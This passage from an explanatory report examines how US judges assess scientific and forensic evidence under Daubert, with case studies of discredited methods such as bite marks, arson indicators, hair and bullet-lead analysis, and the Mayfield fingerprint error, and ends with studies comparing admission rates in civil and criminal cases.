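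Jurors may rely on the judge in turn. *The Gatekeeper Effect* reports an experiment in which people were less critical of expert evidence, and more persuaded by it, when they saw it in a trial than when they saw it outside a courtroom. Telling them that a judge had evaluated the evidence made no further difference, which suggests they had already assumed it. If judges cannot tell good studies from bad ones, this trust makes weak evidence more persuasive than it would be without a gatekeeper.

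### What judges believe about forensic methods

A later survey gives a better impression of judges. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 164 judges from 39 states. The judges rated DNA the most reliable kind of forensic evidence, and bite marks and shoeprints the least. On average they seemed to underestimate the error rates of most forensic methods, but much less than laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners do. Garrett and colleagues describe the judges' views as fairly consistent with the research, whereas many laypeople assume that forensic methods are almost infallible.

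All 164 judges had attended courses at the National Judicial College, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most judges. A judge can also learn that bite marks are weaker evidence than DNA without learning why. Knowing the ranking helps the judge screen bite-mark evidence, but not evidence from a technique that nobody has ranked yet.

A judge who wants an error rate will often have to ask the expert. Murrie, Gardner and Kelley surveyed 183 practising forensic analysts for *Perceptions and estimates of error rates in forensic science*, and most could not say where their discipline's error rates were documented or published. The analysts thought that all types of error were rare and that false positives were the rarest. Their estimates varied widely, and some were unrealistically low. A judge could therefore ask the right question and still receive a confident answer based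 on little evidence.

### Would a real hearing go better?

None of these judges was ruling in a real case. In court, an opposing expert may point out that a study has no control group, the lawyers file written arguments, and the judge can ask questions. Neither a questionnaire nor a written description can show how a judge would rule with that help.

Hearings probably help when an expert has no good answer, as happened with Carlson, the tyre expert. They help less when each expert has a plausible reply to the other, because the judge then has to decide which reply is right. Steiner-Dillon cites case studies published in 1989 by a National Research Council panel, which found that judges struggled with statistical evidence in nearly every setting and made mistakes even when they had spent a lot of time on it. But those cases came before *Daubert*.

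Many judges also rule without a full hearing. Judges in the Garrett survey estimated that 14.7% of their past cases had a hearing on the admissibility of evidence. An experiment in which a judge reads a description and decides may be closer to the other cases than it seems.

Surveys of federal judges show that *Daubert* changed how they behaved. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared a 1991 survey with one that the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, sent to all 619 active district judges in 1998. The 1998 survey asked about each judge's most recent civil trial with expert testimony. Judges in 1998 were more likely to scrutinise experts before trial and to limit or exclude their testimony, but the surveys do not show whether they were excluding the right experts.

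### Training

There is a little evidence that teaching judges more science helps. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, judges with scientific training rated the valid study more highly than untrained judges did, and were less impressed by the study with a confound. But training made no difference to how they rated the studies with a missing control group or possible experimenter bias. The researchers also compared judges who already had training with judges who did not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

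Garrett and colleagues found no link between judges' training and how reliable they thought forensic methods were. But judges with more training saw themselves more as gatekeepers and reported excluding a larger share of evidence. This could mean that training makes judges better at screening evidence, or only stricter.

The content of the training may be part of the problem. CSAFE, the forensic statistics centre behind the survey, reports in its summary, *Results from a national survey of judges support new efforts to expand*, that about 77% of the judges had received training on the legal standards for admitting forensic evidence, but only 24.1% in statistical methods. In *Judicial Gatekeeping*, Eckerd (2026) surveyed 35 Oklahoma judges who handle criminal cases, and almost all thought they needed further training and more accessible resources. Faigman is pessimistic because many judges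 went to law school partly to avoid mathematics.

### The Reference Manual

Judges can also look up the science in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center first published in 1994. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine joined as co-publisher for the third edition in 2011. The Manual has separate guides to subjects such as epidemiology and economic damages. The fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025 with a foreword by Justice Elena Kagan. Dechert's *New Manual On Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap For Courts* (2026) describes its new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science.

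The climate chapter caused a political dispute within weeks. On 29 January 2026, 27 state attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw it. According to Columbia Law School's *Defending the Climate Science Reference Guide*, 22 of them also urged Congress to investigate the Center and potentially cut off its funding. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reports that the Center's director replied on 6 February with a one-sentence letter saying the Center had omitted the chapter. In an open letter quoted in *‘Political Attack’: Scientists Condemn Removal of Climate Chapter*, 28 of the Manual's co-authors protested that judges would now have to rely on the parties' paid witnesses and sometimes cherry-picked literature.

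The National Academies kept the chapter online at first. In August 2026 the National Academy of Sciences took it down too, pending an independent review (Scientific American, *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*). According to Eos' *Climate science has no place in scientific reference manual for judges*, the Academy said the review is about how the chapter was produced and "not about the validity of climate science".

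Critics make two main complaints about the chapter by Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton. A forensic accountant argues in National Law Review's *The Reference Manual Fails Its Own Test* (2026) that the chapter presents contested methods for linking weather events and economic harm to particular companies as settled. He also objects that Wentz and Horton thanked a colleague without disclosing that he is counsel to a law firm suing fossil fuel companies. Wentz and Horton reply that scientists and judges reviewed the chapter extensively, and that it met the same standards as every other chapter.

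Most judges could not settle the first complaint by reading the chapter, because they would need to know the science already. They could look into the second, but it concerns the authors' interests and who checked their work, which a layperson has to ask about with any expert. A judge who relies on a manual still has to trust somebody, and no opposing lawyer cross-examines the manual. It is probably most useful for basic matters that nobody disputes, such as why a study needs a control group. Neither side's arguments about the climate chapter address whether the manual has improved rulings.

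### Experts appointed by the court

A federal judge may appoint an independent expert under Rule 706, as Justice Breyer recommended in *Joiner*. The expert would have no client to please and could tell the judge whether a party's witness represents the mainstream of the field or its fringe.

Judges rarely use their power to appoint experts. Faigman says they think appointed experts cost too much and interfere with a system in which the parties present the evidence. Steiner-Dillon adds that judges often fail to notice that they need help. He cites an experiment in which judges and laypeople were equally bad at disregarding inadmissible information, although both groups believed that judges were better at it. Many courts also apply the reliability rules less strictly when there is no jury, because they assume a judge can evaluate experts without those rules.

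Steiner-Dillon would change the rules so that judges appoint an expert unless they have a reason not to. This would help a judge who does not recognize the gaps in her understanding. But judges appoint experts so rarely that little is known about how much this improves rulings, and a judge may defer to the expert she appointed more than the evidence warrants.

### Peer review for courts

Faigman proposes a cheaper system, in which judges would send the parties' written expert reports to independent scientists, who would review them much as they review journal articles. A nonprofit would run the process, ideally one linked to a body such as the National Academies. The reviewers would not know who had written the report and would normally not testify. The parties could object to the choice of reviewers and respond to the reviews. The parties would pay through the court in civil cases, and the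 public would pay in criminal cases.

The reviewers would consider only questions that go beyond the individual case. In *Joiner*, they could have told the judge whether much can be inferred about lung cancer in adult humans from studies of infant mice given massive doses of PCBs, but they would not have decided whether PCBs caused Robert Joiner's cancer.

To address the problem of closed fields, Faigman also suggests that reviewers be experts in the broader field, but not necessarily in the narrow question. Fingerprint examiners are likely to vouch for fingerprint identification whether or not it is valid, just as tea-leaf readers would vouch for reading tea leaves. Someone would still have to decide how broad the field is, but an organisation that does this regularly should be better at it than a judge who does it once.

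Kovera and McAuliff found that peer review had no effect on the judges they tested, but those judges learned only whether a journal had published the study, so the result does not show whether reading a written review would help. A judge can follow a written objection such as "this study has no control group, so it cannot show that the treatment worked." Written reviews are less useful when two reviewers disagree or when the objection is technical.

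Faigman tried a version of this by co-founding JuriLytics, a company that sold peer reviews of expert reports to lawyers and judges. In one Mississippi case, the trial court appointed it as a technical adviser, and it supplied two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and two more on causation and damages. The state's supreme court mentioned the service favourably. But many lawyers preferred feedback that supported their case, and several judges told Faigman that they did not want to hire a for-profit company. JuriLytics closed in 2020. A nonprofit that works for judges might avoid both problems. However, JuriLytics's history does not show whether its reviews led to better rulings.

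The proposal would work least well in criminal cases. Experts in civil cases usually have to explain their reasoning in detailed reports. A firearms examiner may report only that two bullets match, without listing the marks behind that conclusion or citing any research on the method. Courts would have to demand fuller reports before anyone could review them.

### A rule that assumes understanding

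If Gatowski's figures are roughly right, many judges have had to rule on reliability without understanding some of the factors that *Daubert* gave them. They can still write an opinion that mentions testing, peer review and error rates, and an appeals court reviewing only for abuse of discretion may find nothing wrong with it. In practice they may fall back on general acceptance, applying something close to the Frye test while citing *Daubert*.

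A judge who cannot tell whether a method is reliable should find that the party offering the evidence has not met its burden of proof, and exclude it. This approach is more honest, and it would keep out a lot of bad evidence. But it would also keep out good evidence that the judge does not understand, and a plaintiff with a sound case could lose as a result.

A judge can do better than this by asking whether anyone independent has tested the method on cases with known answers. Courts could require the party offering the expert to answer in plain language before the judge rules. The judge would then need some knowledge of statistics to understand the answer, and fewer than a quarter of the judges in Garrett's survey had received any statistical training.

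## Which forensic methods failed, and how was it found out?

For most of the twentieth century, judges rarely asked whether anyone had tested forensic methods on cases with known answers. Prosecutors called examiners who had examined hairs, tooth marks, bullets, burned floors or fingerprints, and who usually had long experience and few doubts. Some of these examiners were wrong, for different reasons. A method may be invalid, meaning it cannot do what its users think it can. An examiner may claim far more in court than a method can support, even if the method is valid for a more modest purpose. Or an examiner may carry out a generally sound method badly. Anyone deciding whether to trust an expert has to consider all of these problems, because reliable evidence requires both a valid method and a careful examiner.

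### Bite marks

Some dentists claimed they could identify an attacker from bite marks on a victim's skin. They assumed that no two people have the same arrangement of front teeth, that skin records the arrangement accurately, and that a trained dentist can read it. This sounded plausible because dentists do identify dead bodies from dental records. But to identify a body they can examine the whole mouth, including the fillings, whereas a bite mark is a bruise left by a few teeth.

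In December 1991 somebody bit and killed Kim Ancona, who worked in a bar in Phoenix, Arizona. Police asked Ray Krone, a customer at the bar, to bite into a piece of styrofoam. Krone had crooked front teeth, and a forensic dentist told the jury that they had made the bite marks. There was little other evidence against him. The jury convicted him in 1992, and a second jury convicted him again in 1996 after he won a new trial. In 2002 DNA from saliva on Ancona's clothing matched another man, and Krone went free after more than ten years in prison, some of them on death row.

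The dentist may have followed his method carefully, but nobody had shown that its assumptions were true. Skin stretches under a bite and swells afterwards, so the same teeth can leave different marks. *Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018) contrasts the thousands of studies of DNA from a single person with the complete lack of empirical evidence that bite-mark analysis is valid. The President's science advisers did find a few studies when they reviewed forensic methods in 2016. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) reports that examiners in those studies matched marks to the wrong teeth so often that the advisers called the method clearly unreliable.

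### Arson indicators

Fire investigators also relied on a method that nobody had properly tested. They believed they could tell from a burned building whether someone had poured petrol or another fuel in it. They looked for puddle-shaped burns on the floor, which they called pour patterns, and for windows covered in a web of fine cracks, which they took as a sign of unusually rapid heating. Much of this sounded like common sense. Fire rises, so a deep burn on the floor seemed to show that fuel had been there.

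On 23 December 1991 a fire in Corsicana, Texas, killed the three young daughters of Cameron Todd Willingham, who escaped. A deputy state fire marshal, Manuel Vasquez, concluded from burn patterns and other signs that somebody had set the fire on purpose. He told the jury: "The fire tells a story. I am just the interpreter." A prisoner also testified that Willingham had confessed to him in jail. The jury convicted Willingham in August 1992, and Texas executed him on 17 February 2004.

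By the time of the trial, experiments had already shown that investigators were misreading such signs. In 1991 prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, were preparing a case against Gerald Lewis, who had survived a house fire that killed six people. Lewis said the fire had started on a sofa. Two fire experts working for the prosecutors, John Lentini and John DeHaan, furnished a similar house nearby to match and set fire to the sofa without liquid fuel. Within about five minutes the room reached flashover, in which hot smoke collects under the ceiling and radiates so much heat down that everything in the room that can burn catches fire at almost the same time. The floor burns too, and the marks can look just like those left by a poured liquid. Lentini had expected the test to support the prosecution, but the prosecutors dropped the case.

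Later that year a wildfire destroyed thousands of homes in and around Oakland, California. Lentini and his colleagues inspected 50 of the ruins and found the suspicious kind of cracked glass in a dozen of them, although nobody had poured fuel there. In laboratory tests, they could produce the cracks by spraying hot glass with water, as firefighters do, but not by heating glass quickly.

The National Fire Protection Association, which writes fire safety standards, published a guide in 1992 that warned investigators against relying on several of the old signs of arson. The guide came out some months before Willingham's trial, but many investigators were slow to accept it. Shortly before the execution, a chemist, Gerald Hurst, reviewed the case and found no valid evidence of arson. His report reached the governor's office, but the execution went ahead. The Chicago Tribune published an investigation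 ten months later. In 2009 Craig Beyler, a fire scientist hired by the Texas Forensic Science Commission, concluded that the investigators had no scientific basis for calling the fire arson. The physical evidence therefore gave the jury no reason to think there had been a crime, though this does not prove that the fire was an accident, and Texas has never cleared Willingham.

### Microscopic hair comparison

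Hair examiners use a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with one from a suspect, looking at features such as colour, thickness and the distribution of pigment. This can sometimes rule a suspect out. If the hairs look alike, the examiner can say that the suspect might be the source, but not how likely that is, because nobody knows how many other people have hair that looks the same.

For decades, FBI examiners said much more than this. According to Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis here's how the FBI got it wrong* (2017), some stated or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, and others attached a statistical weight to the match. Examiners also cited the large number of hairs they had compared in their careers, as if that showed how rare false matches were. An examiner who never learns which of his matches were false cannot calculate his error rate from the number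 of comparisons he has made, though a juror would probably find that number impressive.

A Washington, D.C., jury convicted Santae Tribble of murder in 1980 after an FBI examiner linked him to a hair in a stocking the killer had apparently worn as a mask. The prosecutor suggested in his closing speech that there might be one chance in 10 million that the hair was someone else's. DNA tests in 2012 showed that none of the 13 hairs from the stocking was Tribble's and that one came from a dog.

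The FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases after courts had exonerated three men in whose trials three different FBI examiners had given flawed testimony. They worked with the Innocence Project, which represents wrongly convicted prisoners, and an association of defence lawyers. The first results appeared in a joint statement, Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015):

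| What the reviewers counted | Result by March 2015 |
|---|---|
| Cases in which FBI examiners may have reported or testified on hair | Nearly 3,000 |
| Cases reviewed so far | About 500 |
| Trials in which an examiner's testimony helped the prosecution | 268 |
| Trials among these with erroneous statements | 257 (96%) |
| Examiners who made erroneous statements in testimony or reports | 26 of 28 |
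| Death-penalty cases among these trials | At least 35 |
| Death-penalty cases with errors | 33 |

Nine of the defendants in the death-penalty cases had already been executed, and five had died of other causes on death row.

The 96% is the share of trials in which an examiner made a claim that the science did not support. It does not measure how often the hair came from somebody else, and many of these defendants may have been guilty. But the errors were not random slips, which would sometimes have helped the defence. According to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015), a summary of the Washington Post's reporting on the review, the examiners' overstatements favoured the prosecution in more than 95% of the trials.

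The review also left out state and local laboratories. FBI examiners had trained between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts in the same flawed techniques, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015). If a defence lawyer had asked a second analyst for an opinion, that analyst might well have learned to overstate matches from the same FBI examiners as the first.

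The FBI treated the problem as overstatement. It stopped its examiners from making such claims and now uses DNA testing as well as the microscope. The President's science advisers were harsher. In 2016, Koehler reports, they found no studies showing that microscopic hair comparison was valid and reliable. Both positions make some sense. A microscope can show that a blond hair did not come from a suspect with black hair, but nobody had shown that it could do what most of those 268 juries were told it could.

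### Bullet lead

The clearest case of overstatement was FBI testimony about bullet lead. When a bullet is too damaged to compare with a gun, a chemist can still measure the traces of antimony, arsenic and other elements in its lead, as the FBI did from the 1960s onwards. If a bullet from a victim had the same composition as cartridges found in a suspect's home, FBI examiners sometimes told juries that the bullets had come from the same box, or from boxes made at the same place on about the same day. The measurements presented to jurors were precise and accurate, and they came from the country's best-known crime laboratory.

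The examiners drew mistaken conclusions from them. A committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, estimated in *Forensic Analysis* (2004) that one batch of melted lead of uniform composition could yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets. With 50 bullets to a box, that is between 240 and 700,000 boxes. A single box may also contain bullets from several batches. If shops in the suspect's town had received a large delivery from one batch, many of his neighbours might have owned matching bullets. The examiners did not know how manufacturers and shops had distributed the bullets.

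William Tobin, a retired FBI metallurgist, began to question the method with Erik Randich, a metallurgist from outside the FBI. They and two colleagues published a critical study in 2002, and the FBI asked the National Research Council for a review. The council's committee found that the chemical measurements were sound but that the claims about boxes and dates were not. The FBI stopped the tests in September 2005, although it said it still supported their scientific foundation. Many of the defendants did not hear about any of this. In 2007, when the Washington Post and the television programme 60 Minutes investigated, the FBI agreed to look for cases with misleading testimony.

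The FBI could measure lead accurately, and a judge who asked only about that would have been reassured. But the judge also had to ask what the measurement showed about the suspect. This gap between data and opinion troubled the Supreme Court in *Joiner*.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint identification has much better support than the other methods. Skene reports that the President's science advisers and the American Association for the Advancement of Science both found that studies support its basic validity, although examiners make more mistakes than people used to think. In 2004 the FBI made one of these mistakes, and the people who checked its work made the same one.

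On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent out a digital image of it. The FBI's computer searched millions of prints and returned 20 candidates, the fourth of whom was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, concluded that the print was Mayfield's. A second examiner verified this, and a unit chief agreed. The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, a status that allows the government to hold a person whose testimony it needs. On 19 May, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail the next day, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

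Fingerprint examiners compare points, the places where ridges end or split. The print on the bag shared an unusual arrangement of as many as ten points with Mayfield's left index finger. Searching by computer made such a coincidence more likely. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a finger has one chance in 100 million of resembling a given print this closely by accident. If the police compare the ten fingers of someone they already suspect, they have one chance in 10 million of being misled. If a computer searches the fingers of 50 million people, it should find about five accidental matches. The search picks out the closest prints in the file, and Daoud's were not in it.

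The coincidence did not make the error inevitable. The Office of the Inspector General, which investigates misconduct and failures within the Justice Department, found that the examiners had also made several mistakes of their own:

- They reasoned backwards. Having found the similar points, Green began to see further features in the blurred Madrid print that were really in Mayfield's.
- They relied on tiny details such as the shapes of pores, which can vary between two prints from the same finger, and passed over the details that did not agree.
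- They explained differences away. The upper left part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield at all. Under the FBI's own rule, one unexplained difference rules out an identification, so they decided that this part came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. The ridges ran continuously across the gap, which suggested a single touch.

Stricter counting would not necessarily have helped. Some countries require 12 matching points, and the examiners believed they had at least 15.

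#### Why the checks failed

The second examiner, John Massey, was a retired FBI examiner working on contract. He knew when he started that a colleague had already made the identification. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, did not do a complete examination and later admitted that his high opinion of Green and Massey had biased him. Since Wieners took the post in 2001, his unit had made thousands of identifications and no dispute between an examiner and a verifier had reached him, so either the first examiners were extraordinarily good or the verifiers were not checking very much.

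The court then took the approach Justice Breyer favoured and appointed its own expert, Kenneth Moses, who had worked in the San Francisco police crime laboratory for 27 years. On 19 May, Moses testified that the comparison was "quite difficult" but that the print was Mayfield's. He had found 16 matching points. The FBI learned about Daoud the same day.

Several members of an international panel that the FBI convened said that Massey's verification was tainted because he knew Green's answer. The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence that this had caused the error. Massey had declined to be interviewed and had left no notes of his reasoning, and colleagues said that he would not have let another examiner influence him. The investigators also gave weight to Moses's agreement with the identification, because he had no FBI colleague to contradict.

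Moses's agreement is weaker evidence on this point than it looks. He did not work for the FBI, but he knew he was reviewing an FBI identification. He also received the same pair of prints, which a computer had paired because they were alike. Mayfield's own lawyers chose him, but from a list of three experts whom the FBI Laboratory had recommended. All four examiners faced the same misleading likeness, and at least three of them knew the expected answer. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement was much weaker evidence than four independent identifications would have been.

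Not everyone who knew the expected answer agreed with it. The Spanish police had reported a negative result on 13 April. Two days later, without asking for their reasons, the FBI replied that it was "absolutely confident". An FBI examiner went to Madrid to explain the identification, and the Spanish laboratory then assigned three teams to look again. They found seven points that seemed to match Mayfield, but also differences they could not explain. The Spanish examiners apparently disagreed somewhat among themselves, since the FBI's representative in Madrid wrote on 7 May that some of them accepted the FBI's finding.

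By April the FBI's examiners had also learned something they had not known when they made the identification, that Mayfield was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The investigators concluded that this knowledge probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider. One examiner admitted that they might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American television advertisements.

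The case ended because Spanish police found Daoud through other evidence. Suspects in the bombings had blown themselves up in a flat near Madrid, and documents in the wreckage bore his name. His right middle finger matched the print on the bag, including the part that had not fitted Mayfield, and his thumb matched a second print there. Without those documents, the FBI might never have had another person's prints to compare.

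The error came partly from the method itself, not only from how people carried it out. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's follow-up, *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), noted that the examiners had broken none of the laboratory's explicit procedures. Those procedures had let Green look at Mayfield's print before recording what he could see in the one from Madrid. The FBI now requires examiners to finish and document that first step before they see any candidate's prints. It also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. Several of the most important recommendations were still waiting on research in 2011, seven years after the error.

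### The 2009 National Academy of Sciences report

In 2009 a committee of scientists, judges and other scholars reviewed all of forensic science for the National Academy of Sciences. The committee's report, *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method that researchers had rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty.

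Koehler sets out the committee's main criticisms. Researchers had done little rigorous testing of the basic premises of many forensic fields. Examiners of firearms, hair, handwriting and bite marks, among others, had not yet shown that their approach was valid or that their conclusions were accurate. The standard fingerprint method did not guard against bias or ensure that two examiners would reach the same result. Forensic examiners had no standard vocabulary, so jurors could not know what a word like "match" meant. The committee called for a major overhaul and said the courts had done almost nothing to make forensic scientists test their claims.

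The methods on the committee's list had not been validated, but some might still turn out to work well when tested. The committee thought there was some scientific support for the belief that everyone's fingerprints are different and stay the same for life. Until a method was tested, though, an examiner had no basis for telling a jury how often it fails, and jurors were unlikely to notice that this evidence was missing. Koehler presented 322 jury-eligible Americans with three false claims about forensic science, including that scientific tests give a reliable basis for estimating how accurate most forensic methods are. Nearly two-thirds believed all three.

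Prosecutors and forensic organisations rejected much of this criticism, especially when the President's science advisers renewed it in 2016. Some argued that training and daily experience are also evidence that an examiner is reliable. But most forensic examiners get little or no feedback on their mistakes, as Skene points out. Judge Jed Rakoff once asked a firearms examiner for his error rate, and the examiner said it was zero. When Rakoff asked how that could be, the examiner explained that every case in which he had testified had ended in a conviction.

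### What exonerations can and cannot show

An exoneration, in which officials or a court clear a convicted person, is one of the few times anyone checks forensic testimony against better evidence. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report*, false or misleading forensic evidence featured in 42 of that year's 147 exonerations, or 29%. The registry later revised the count to 44 of 158, about the same share. For 2025, it found such evidence in 39 exonerations, or 40%, according to an April 14, 2026, blog post quoting its latest report.

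The number of cases fell from 44 to 39 in 2025, but the percentage rose because total exonerations fell further, to just under 100. The increase therefore does not mean that forensic evidence got worse that year. Many of the convictions were also decades old, so the figures reflect past laboratories more than present ones.

The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) ranks false forensic evidence as the third most common cause of wrongful death sentences, with official misconduct first. By 2015, the Innocence Project had recorded 329 wrongful convictions overturned by DNA evidence, 74 of which had involved faulty evidence from microscopic hair comparison.

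These exonerations are not a random sample of convictions, or even of wrongful ones. To be exonerated, a prisoner usually needs a lawyer, years of work and surviving evidence, and lawyers are more likely to take on a murder than a burglary. So it does not follow that forensic evidence is false in 40% of trials, or that it contributes to 40% of wrongful convictions. A single case can involve flawed forensic evidence, a lying witness and a bad defence lawyer, and the registry's count does not show which of them led the jury to convict.

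The sample also skews the comparison between methods. Hairs contain DNA and biters leave saliva, so a later test could show that the examiner had blamed the wrong person, but no DNA test can show that a fire was an accident or that a bullet came from another box. If exonerations reveal fewer errors of those kinds, the reason may be that such errors are harder to prove.

### Who exposed the errors

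| Case | Who exposed the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Bite marks: Ray Krone | DNA analysts | 10 years from his first conviction |
| Arson: Cameron Todd Willingham | Outside fire scientists, followed by journalists | Over 11 years from conviction to Hurst's report, days before the execution |
| Hair: Santae Tribble | DNA analysts | 32 years from his conviction |
| Hair: FBI testimony in general | Defence lawyers, journalists and the FBI, after DNA exonerations | At least 15 years, since the review covered work done before 2000 |
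| Bullet lead | A retired FBI metallurgist and outside scientists | About 40 years from the first use until the FBI stopped |
| Fingerprint: Brandon Mayfield | Spanish police | Two months from the identification |

The FBI helped uncover these failures by commissioning the bullet-lead review and opening its hair files to defence lawyers, which many organisations would not have done. But in both cases it acted after somebody else had raised the problem. Those people had usually left the field or never belonged to it. An examiner still working in it would have had to question his own past testimony and his colleagues'.

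To find an error, outsiders also needed something to compare the examiner's answer with. Lentini and DeHaan knew how their test fire had started because they had lit it themselves. They needed only one house and a few minutes to show that a pour pattern can appear without any liquid. Investigators could have run the same experiment decades earlier.

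## Why did courts keep admitting methods that had not been tested?

Courts could have pushed forensic examiners to run such experiments by refusing their testimony until they did. From 1993 federal judges had a standard that seemed to require this, and many states adopted it. Civil defendants used it to keep out many of the experts against them. Criminal defendants mostly failed to exclude experts, although some methods used against them had hardly any research behind them.

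### Civil and criminal cases

Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill studied 399 opinions that federal trial judges wrote in civil cases between 1980 and 1999 for RAND's *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001). According to their figures, as reported in Jurs's *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* (2015), the chance that an expert's reliability would come up was between 68% and 71% in the four years before *Daubert* and between 76% and 89% in the four years after. Judges also became more likely to find the expert unreliable. Dixon and Gill concluded that judges had tightened their standards, but they could not tell whether the stricter rulings were better.

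Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, compared civil and criminal cases by searching for every published opinion that cited *Daubert* in its first six years. He found nearly 1,600. In the six years before *Daubert*, federal trial judges had cited *Frye* in only 17 civil and 12 criminal opinions. In the next six, they cited *Daubert* in 584 civil and 65 criminal opinions, so most of the growth was in civil cases.

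Risinger then counted who won. He read all the criminal cases, while his research assistant read a large sample of the federal civil ones.

| Who objected to whose expert | Success in federal appeals courts | Success in federal trial courts | Success in state courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendant to the prosecution's | 6 of 67 | 1 of 12, and only in part | 50 of 211 |
| Prosecution to the criminal defendant's | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | About three-quarters of 70 |
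| Civil defendant to the plaintiff's | Nearly two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds | 40% |

Even the six successes in the federal appeals courts were mostly small. Only one was a decision to overturn a conviction because the prosecution's expert evidence was unreliable.

Risinger did not think these figures proved that judges applied a double standard. Prosecutors might offer better experts than civil plaintiffs do, or criminal defendants might routinely object to sound evidence. Appeals also leave out some exclusions of prosecution experts, because the prosecution cannot appeal if the jury then acquits. The trial court figures are harder to explain away, although they cover only twelve cases. Risinger found no trial court opinion that completely excluded a prosecution expert, and he thought a judge who did so would almost certainly have written one, at least the first time that kind of evidence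 came up.

Groscup, Penrod and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, studied 693 criminal appeals from the five and a half years on either side of the *Daubert* decision. Trial judges in these cases had admitted 95.8% of the prosecution's experts and 7.8% of the defendants'. Much of this gap comes from the way cases reach an appeals court rather than from bias. Almost all the appeals came from convicted defendants, who challenge rulings that admitted the prosecution's expert or excluded their own, and have no reason to challenge rulings they won.

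Trial judges admitted 75.4% of the experts in the cases before *Daubert* and 72.2% in those after it, which was not a statistically significant change. In the appeals courts' opinions, the average number of words about *Daubert* rose from 37 to 218. The average for error rates stayed at about seven words, and the average for falsifiability was even lower in both periods. (These averages include opinions that never mentioned the subject.) Seven words are too few to examine an error rate, though word counts don't measure what persuaded a judge.

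*A Tale of Two Dauberts* lists several other scholars who noticed the same split. One of them, Margaret Berger, wrote in 2003 that courts screened experts rigorously in civil cases but showed no sign of doing so in criminal ones.

### Whether the choice of test matters

If judges in criminal cases behaved much the same before and after *Daubert*, the wording of the test may matter less than lawyers assume. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, looked for an effect in civil cases without relying on what judges wrote. A defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, which is called removal. If the federal courts' *Daubert* standard is stricter than *Frye*, defendants in *Frye* states have an extra reason to move their cases. They lose that reason when their state adopts *Daubert*, so removals should fall.

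Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in 1997, while neighbouring New York kept *Frye*. Defendants moved 0.35% of Connecticut's injury and similar civil cases to federal court in 1994 and 0.31% in 2000, and Cheng and Yoon found no significant change relative to nearby New York counties. Across 16 states, after allowing for differences between states and years, they estimated that following *Daubert* lowered this removal rate by about 0.005 percentage points, which is almost nothing. But the margin of error ran from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.17. A fall of 0.18 points would be large in a state such as Connecticut, where the rate was about 0.3%, so the 16-state results do not rule out a large effect.

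Jurs and DeVito (2013), in *The Stricter Standard*, used Cheng and Yoon's method on about 4 million cases and reached the opposite conclusion. Removals to federal court from *Frye* states rose after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*, and fell when a state adopted it too. They argued that Cheng and Yoon had miscounted removals and included data that hid the effect.

Their result fits better with what Dixon and Gill found in federal courts. But removals show only what civil defendants expected judges to do. A defendant in a state criminal trial usually cannot move the case to federal court. The few studies of criminal rulings found little difference between the two tests. In one that Cheng and Yoon mention, Pamela Jensen looked at 32 state appeal decisions on three kinds of scientific evidence. The states disagreed a good deal about what to admit, but their disagreements did not correspond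 to whether they used *Frye* or *Daubert*.

### What published opinions leave out

Cheng and Yoon studied removals to federal court because they distrusted studies of judicial opinions. State courts hear most cases, but few state trial judges publish their rulings. Most civil cases settle, often before a judge rules on an expert. A judge's published reasons may differ from the real ones, and researchers have to interpret the published reasons.

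If judges become stricter, lawyers may also stop offering their weakest experts. The share of experts that judges exclude could then stay the same even though the evidence had improved. The flat line in Groscup's figures therefore does not rule out some real change, although the forensic methods that prosecutors kept using suggest there was little.

Lawyers also challenge experts less often than published opinions suggest. Jurs surveyed 158 state judges in six states, about 16% of those he invited. Two-thirds said that lawyers challenged an expert's reliability in 5% or fewer of the cases with experts. In most trials, then, the judge never has to decide whether a method works, because no lawyer challenges it.

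### Why judges let the evidence in

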